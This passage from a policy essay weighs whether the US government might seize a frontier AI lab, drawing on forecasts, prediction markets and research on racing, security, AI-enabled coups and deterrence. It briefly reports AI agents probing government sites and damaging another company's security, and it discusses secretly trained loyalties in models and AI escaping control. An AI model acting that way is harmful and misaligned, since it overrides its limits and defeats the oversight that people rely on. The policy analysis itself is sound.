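Trump's opposition to regulation is the simplest explanation for why he did not take over a lab, but opposition to general rules better explains why the accord was voluntary. On the day he signed it, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He also has allies who would object to a takeover. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, and urges the country to resist them. But Trump's administration had already cut off two Anthropic models and tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company.

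The labs' cooperation gave him less reason to go further. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed the government sites, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic also delayed its next training run. When a lab stops after something goes wrong, oversight looks effective, so a takeover requires greater danger to justify it. The company that was treated most harshly had refused a government demand, which fits this explanation. Fear of a takeover may also have encouraged the cooperation. In March, according to Futurism, the journalist Casey Newton suggested that the pressure on the industry would ease if OpenAI could agree on acceptable terms with the Pentagon and other labs joined.

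Cost is a weaker explanation. It can explain why nobody proposed spending more than $1 trillion on OpenAI after the July attack, but the government had cheaper ways to gain control, such as demanding a golden share or trying to limit OpenAI's training with an allocation order. As far as anyone has reported, it did neither.

The incidents may have been too mild to prompt a takeover. The agents did real damage to another company's security, but there were no known deaths, and OpenAI could still stop its own training. In the Norwood example's terms, the incidents might have raised the estimated chance of disaster from 2 percent to 5, which is enough to justify oversight but not a takeover. This, together with the labs' cooperation, seems to be the best explanation for why the government did not seize a lab. If so, the same president could respond very differently to a deadly accident, or to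 a lab that hid one.

Politics could also change the result. The administration has tried to improve AI's reputation by renaming it "super intelligence", and Trump wants to require companies to use the term in their securities filings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Democrats won at least 252 of the 435 House seats, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects their committees to start investigations in January. Hearings could make stricter oversight more popular, though Trump could still veto a law.

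### What insiders expect

Sam Altman said in early March 2026, during the Pentagon dispute, that a government project might be better but did not seem likely. He had an interest in the question because his company was making its own deal with the Pentagon.

Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, was blunter. Futurism quoted him as warning that Silicon Valley would bring about nationalization if it took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point." Karp was combining two of the triggers, which are more plausible together than either is alone, because public anger would make it politically easier for the government to act on a military grievance. But Palantir sells to the military, so he also had a commercial reason to urge other companies to cooperate.

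David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has objected to measures much milder than a takeover. After Amodei's November essay, he called the proposed audits and evaluations "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot, Ya Libnan reported. His objection doesn't predict whether the government will nationalize a lab, but someone who thinks mandatory audits go too far is unlikely to advise the president to seize one.

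Kalash wrote in July that governments in most democracies were unlikely to seize the leading labs, but that their claims on AI companies would keep growing. Events since then fit that view better than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028, though his deadline has not passed.

### Forecasts and prediction markets

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop produced the most careful estimate. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy gave an average 34 percent chance that a project led by the U.S. government would build and acquire the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

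A project counts as government-led only if officials decide when training starts and stops, and acquire the final model to use as they see fit. That level of control is close to absorption. Anderson-Samways and Delaney explain that a law would not meet this standard if it only let the president halt training, or only made a lab hand over a copy of its model.

| How the government might lead the project | Probability |
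|---|---|
| A consortium of labs | 14 percent |
| One private contractor | 9 percent |
| A government laboratory | 4 percent |
| Nationalizing a company partway through | 4 percent |
| Legally compelling a company | 3 percent |

The two coercive routes account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Participants expected the government to prefer methods that let it draw on private talent. If the government did lead such a project, they estimated a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

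These estimates are very uncertain. The participants' average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and their discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Their answers could also depend on which past cases they used for comparison. In a set of 35 past American innovations, the government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the advances in AI. The workshop took place before the incidents of 2026.

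Questions on prediction sites cover shorter periods. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) collects forecasts without bets. Kalshi lets people bet real money, and both PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI have recorded its prices. Manifold uses play money and has hosted several versions of the nationalization question, including *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and one copied in CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*.

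| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029? | November 2025 | 20 percent | Metaculus, 82 forecasters |
| Will the US government take control of any AI company or project before 2030? | March 2026 | 37 percent | Kalshi, from PredictMarketCap |
| The same question | June 2026 | 40 percent | Kalshi, from Octagon AI |
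| America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029 | September 2025 | 23 percent | Manifold |
| Any frontier AI company, "hard nationalization" by January 1, 2030 | September 2025 | 47 percent | Manifold |
| Any frontier AI company, "soft nationalization" by January 1, 2030 | September 2025 | 78 percent | Manifold |
| Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030? | June 2026 | 65 percent | Manifold, 39 forecasters, from CoinRithm |

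The real-money price is less reliable than it might seem, because traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. The question also covers "operational control of any private AI company or project," so a brief takeover of a small defense startup might count even though it would not affect a frontier lab's lead.

Manifold's definitions vary even more. Its "hard" version requires majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control of the company. A lab could meet the "soft" version if the government placed permanent liaisons with broad authority inside it and required a license for large training runs. Amodei's proposals could come close to that, though he presents them as regulation.

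Some of the play-money prices are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* listed a 42 percent chance that a top American lab would be nationalized by 2030. It also listed a 44 percent chance that the United States or Britain would nationalize a frontier lab by 2035, only two points higher despite the five extra years and the second country. Part of the gap between Metaculus and Kalshi is easier to justify, because a new president takes office in January 2029, after the Metaculus question ends but almost a year before the Kalshi one ends.

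## The case for and against a state takeover

A takeover could be a mistake even if some trigger makes it likely. Much of the argument is about a merged project. If the government took over only Norwood, the other labs would keep competing with it, but the arguments about giving officials control of very powerful AI would still apply.

In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed how a merger would affect racing, power and security. They found it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but tentatively guessed that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

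### Would one project be safer?

Competing labs have reason to hurry. If Norwood spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may take its customers. A single project would not face that pressure at home, and with a larger lead over foreign labs, it could pause at the most dangerous point. Forethought places that point between AI that matches people and superintelligence, when safety research would be particularly valuable. A project 12 months ahead could pause there for six months and still be ahead.

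More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of three labs has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single equally careful project. The gap is smaller if the labs use similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

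A single project might be less careful, though. Competing labs have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A monopoly has less reason to do any of this, and its own teams might race each other. Regulation could also slow a race between companies without merging them.

The project might not use its lead for safety. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to order a pause. China might merge its own labs in response, and a slow transfer could use up the lead before the project trained anything.

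The events of 2026 do little to support the safety argument for a takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training while they were competing, though Anthropic's delay was short. The Pentagon demanded that labs drop their limits on military use, which is a reason to doubt that officials would be more cautious than the companies, although dropping those limits is different from skipping safety tests. A law creating the government project could require a pause at a defined level of capability, but without such a rule, the safety argument depends on trusting whoever is in charge.

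### Would its secrets be safer?

The case for a state project is stronger on security. The project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could draw on the government's counterintelligence agencies, whose help RAND thought any lab would need to withstand attacks by a leading state. Forethought agrees that a state project's model weights would probably be harder to steal.

But a project meant to win a race would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Criminal groups and weaker states might give up as security improved, whereas China has the skill and money to keep trying. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

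Extreme centralization would also make a project more vulnerable to a single military strike, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap*. They add that if a rival's spies can get in, the rival may keep pace, and if they can't, it may use force instead. But a rival that obtained some of Norwood's methods might neither keep pace nor become desperate enough to attack. Still, their argument suggests that perfect secrecy would carry a risk of attack.

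The government could instead protect several labs, or set strict standards and make the companies pay to meet them. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they say they are not security experts. If they are right, the risk of theft is a much better argument for government help than for government ownership.

### Who should own a weapon?

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes a more radical case for public control. He calls frontier AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" should not own, and he wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying. His argument is about sovereignty, so it does not depend on whether a takeover would preserve the lead.

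Some of Ackerman's best evidence comes from the labs' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Ackerman argues that the public cannot see inside the labs, so it has no way to know whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

He also attacks Anthropic's 50-person threshold for blocking a model, which comes from a draft bill that also sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage. He treats these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. But he has reason to object to a company helping choose its own threshold.

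The government could not lawfully do what Ackerman proposes, because the Act no longer allows seizures and the Constitution requires compensation. He also dislikes the labs' growing ties to the security agencies, yet a seizure would put the labs under the president who commands those agencies. He would need to explain how the public could control government officials better than it now controls the labs' owners.

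Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against state control because it would replace the trial and error of markets with officials' decisions about which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. In his view, government control of communications technology has endangered free speech as well as innovation. He also rejects government shareholdings and profit-sharing, because he thinks they rest on the same belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

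Thierer's concern about speech is especially strong for chatbots. A government that owned the country's main chatbot could influence what the chatbot told voters about the government. His argument from competition is less convincing for a model that can shut down power grids, because governments do not normally let a market decide who gets such weapons. He also groups together measures with very different effects, from a 5 percent shareholding to full government ownership.

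### How a small group could seize power

The most specific objection to a single project is that its own leaders might use it to stage a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old protection against coups, the need for many people to cooperate. They describe three dangers, which could combine as follows.

1. The government and the armed forces replace people with AI systems. Soldiers and officials who might have refused an illegal order are no longer needed.
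2. Leaders make those systems loyal to themselves. They may do so openly, or someone inside the AI project may train in a secret loyalty that tests do not detect.
3. A few people keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development.
4. The group becomes strong enough to take control before anyone else can stop it.

A single project makes this easier. Suppose the director of a merged project secretly trains the army's model to obey him. If there were three labs, the army could ask a competitor to examine the model or buy some of its systems elsewhere, but with only one, the inspectors might have to rely on tools and experts from the director's own organization. With no domestic competitor pushing it to sell its best models, the project could also more easily keep them for itself.

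Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, strengthen oversight of the projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A complete merger would make it very hard to buy from more than one supplier.

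Supporters of a takeover can reply that the head of a private lab could also train its AI models to have a secret loyalty. Elections, courts and Congress may restrain a government project better than a board of directors restrains a founder. If one company pulled far ahead during a fast takeoff, competition would no longer restrain it.

Forethought accepts part of this reply, agreeing that the danger a merger adds depends on how concentrated the industry would otherwise become, and that a well-designed project could have checks and balances. But those checks would be government policy, which is easier to reverse than competition. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no convincing plan. That seems a good reason to keep at least two or three capable labs, as long as they stay close to each other in capability.

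### Would rivals tolerate it?

A project that survived these domestic problems might still provoke an attack by a rival state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project before it succeeds. They could start by covertly sabotaging training runs and escalate to attacks on data centers.

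Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers and could be stable, but governments would have to make clear how they would respond to particular steps, build data centers far from cities and allow rivals some view inside them.

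Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the important decision-makers must already believe in MAIM, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such standoff temporary.

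Even a credible threat of attack might fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes one of the objections raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND paper on the proposal. The objection is that a country that gives in loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

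Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats of sabotage would still be useful. A country that protected its data centers against attack would have less to spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This shows that sabotage could slow a determined rival, but not that the threat would make the rival stop.

Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis warns that this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

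A takeover would create only part of this danger, because a private Norwood with the same model could also frighten a foreign government. But foreigners can buy access to a private company's products and own some of its shares. A secret state project that shut them out would look much more like preparation for domination.

### The argument in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if two beliefs that lead people to favor one are true. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman use these beliefs as premises and do not themselves claim that superintelligence would win wars.

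If both are true, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this risk in only three cases, and each has a serious problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but the data centers would probably be too large to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then it would be too close to leave time for safety.

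A decisive advantage also requires a very sudden improvement in AI. If progress were gradual, rivals could catch up or intervene. But people would be most likely to lose control of AI if progress were sudden. And if the project succeeded, the few people who ran it would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a treaty could work without perfect inspections.

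The result depends heavily on the 2 points for winning alone. If winning alone is worth *w* points instead, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − *w*), as long as *w* is below 10.

| Value of winning alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 points | More than 11 percent |
| 6 points | More than 20 percent |
| 9 points | More than 50 percent |
| 10 points or more | Restraint is never the better choice |

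Someone who thinks America would probably avoid war, keep control of its AI and use its power well could put the value above 10. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, such as the chance of losing control, and partly about how good American dominance would be.

Inspections also look less promising than they did in 2024. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They expected a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI work. But the leading companies now train their best models to sell to the public and also want those models to help build their successors. Inspectors could still see enormous data centers, but they might struggle to tell which training runs broke the treaty.

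A government could also take over a lab to slow it down. *The Manhattan Trap* argues most strongly against a takeover meant to win a race, and gives little reason to oppose one meant to slow a lab down. A treaty might even be easier to carry out if officials already decided what the lab trained.

Other researchers also worry about racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

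### Facts and values

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | What might help resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Would a merger lengthen the lead? | Facts | A small joint training run by two labs |
| Is one project harder to rob than three? | Facts | Paying skilled attackers to attempt a theft |
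| Can auditors find secret loyalties? | Facts | One team plants them and another looks for them |
| Would China attack or hold back? | Facts about intentions | Intelligence, negotiations and, less reliably, war games |
| May private owners hold such power? | Values | Public debate and elections |
| How much risk of dictatorship is acceptable to reduce other dangers? | Values, once the risks are known | Public debate and elections |

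Suppose a merger would reduce the chance of AI escaping human control by a fifth but raise the chance of a dictatorship by 3 percentage points. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent without the merger, the merger lowers it by 2 points, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship. If it is 40 percent, the merger lowers it by 8 points, which is more. Two people who consider the outcomes equally bad could therefore disagree about the merger because they estimate the original chance of losing control differently.

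Now suppose they agree on 10 percent, but one of them thinks a dictatorship is only half as bad as losing control. For that person the extra risk counts as 1.5 points, so the merger is worthwhile. Further research on AI would not settle this disagreement.

Forethought acknowledges how much its guess depends on such estimates. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher might accept their reasoning about power and still favor a merger.

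### What opponents would do instead

Most opponents of a merger still want the government to act. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which would leave companies to decide what to build. Such measures would address concerns about jobs or fraud better than the danger of a secret training run, because a general rule often takes effect only after the harm.

Licensing would let officials act earlier. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring labs to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Norwood would keep its staff, customers and weights, but it could not start training until the body approved its safety plans. If the same rule applied to its domestic rivals, Norwood would lose less ground by being cautious. But the licensing body would become powerful, and a president who controlled it could favor a friendly lab. The body would need independent members,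 published standards and a right of appeal.

Outside auditors could check whether a lab followed such rules. The auditors in the voluntary White House Accord would be more useful if they had a legal right to enter the lab and a duty to report to someone who could stop a training run. Auditors also need enough computing power and skilled staff to test the models themselves, or they will mostly check paperwork.

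A different kind of rule would limit the leader's advantage by making it share its models. Forethought suggests requiring the leading lab to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The lab might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model. If effective computing grows 25-fold a year, because hardware and algorithms each improve fivefold, a tenfold gap represents about nine months of progress. The rule would therefore do nothing about Norwood's present lead, which is only six months. If progress became ten times faster, Norwood would cross the same gap in under a month, and the rule would start to matter. Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

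If a merger happened anyway, Congress could limit what the merged project did. In one of Hadshar and Davidson's designs, the project would only carry out the initial, most expensive stage of training and test the result for safety. Private companies would then adapt models close to the best ones and compete to sell them. The government would control the most dangerous stage, and the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

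Allies could also share control through a joint project, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. On a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discussed one model, Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. An AI project on that model would treat advanced AI as commercial infrastructure that several countries own, rather than as a weapon. Partners with votes could make it harder for one president to misuse the project, though they might also slow its decisions. China would probably still see an American-led coalition as a threat unless it could join or inspect the work.

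All these alternatives require a competent government, and so does a takeover. Forethought points out that a government able to run one project well would probably also be good at regulating several. If officials regulated Norwood and its rivals poorly, that would therefore be a weak argument for putting the same officials in charge of a merged lab.
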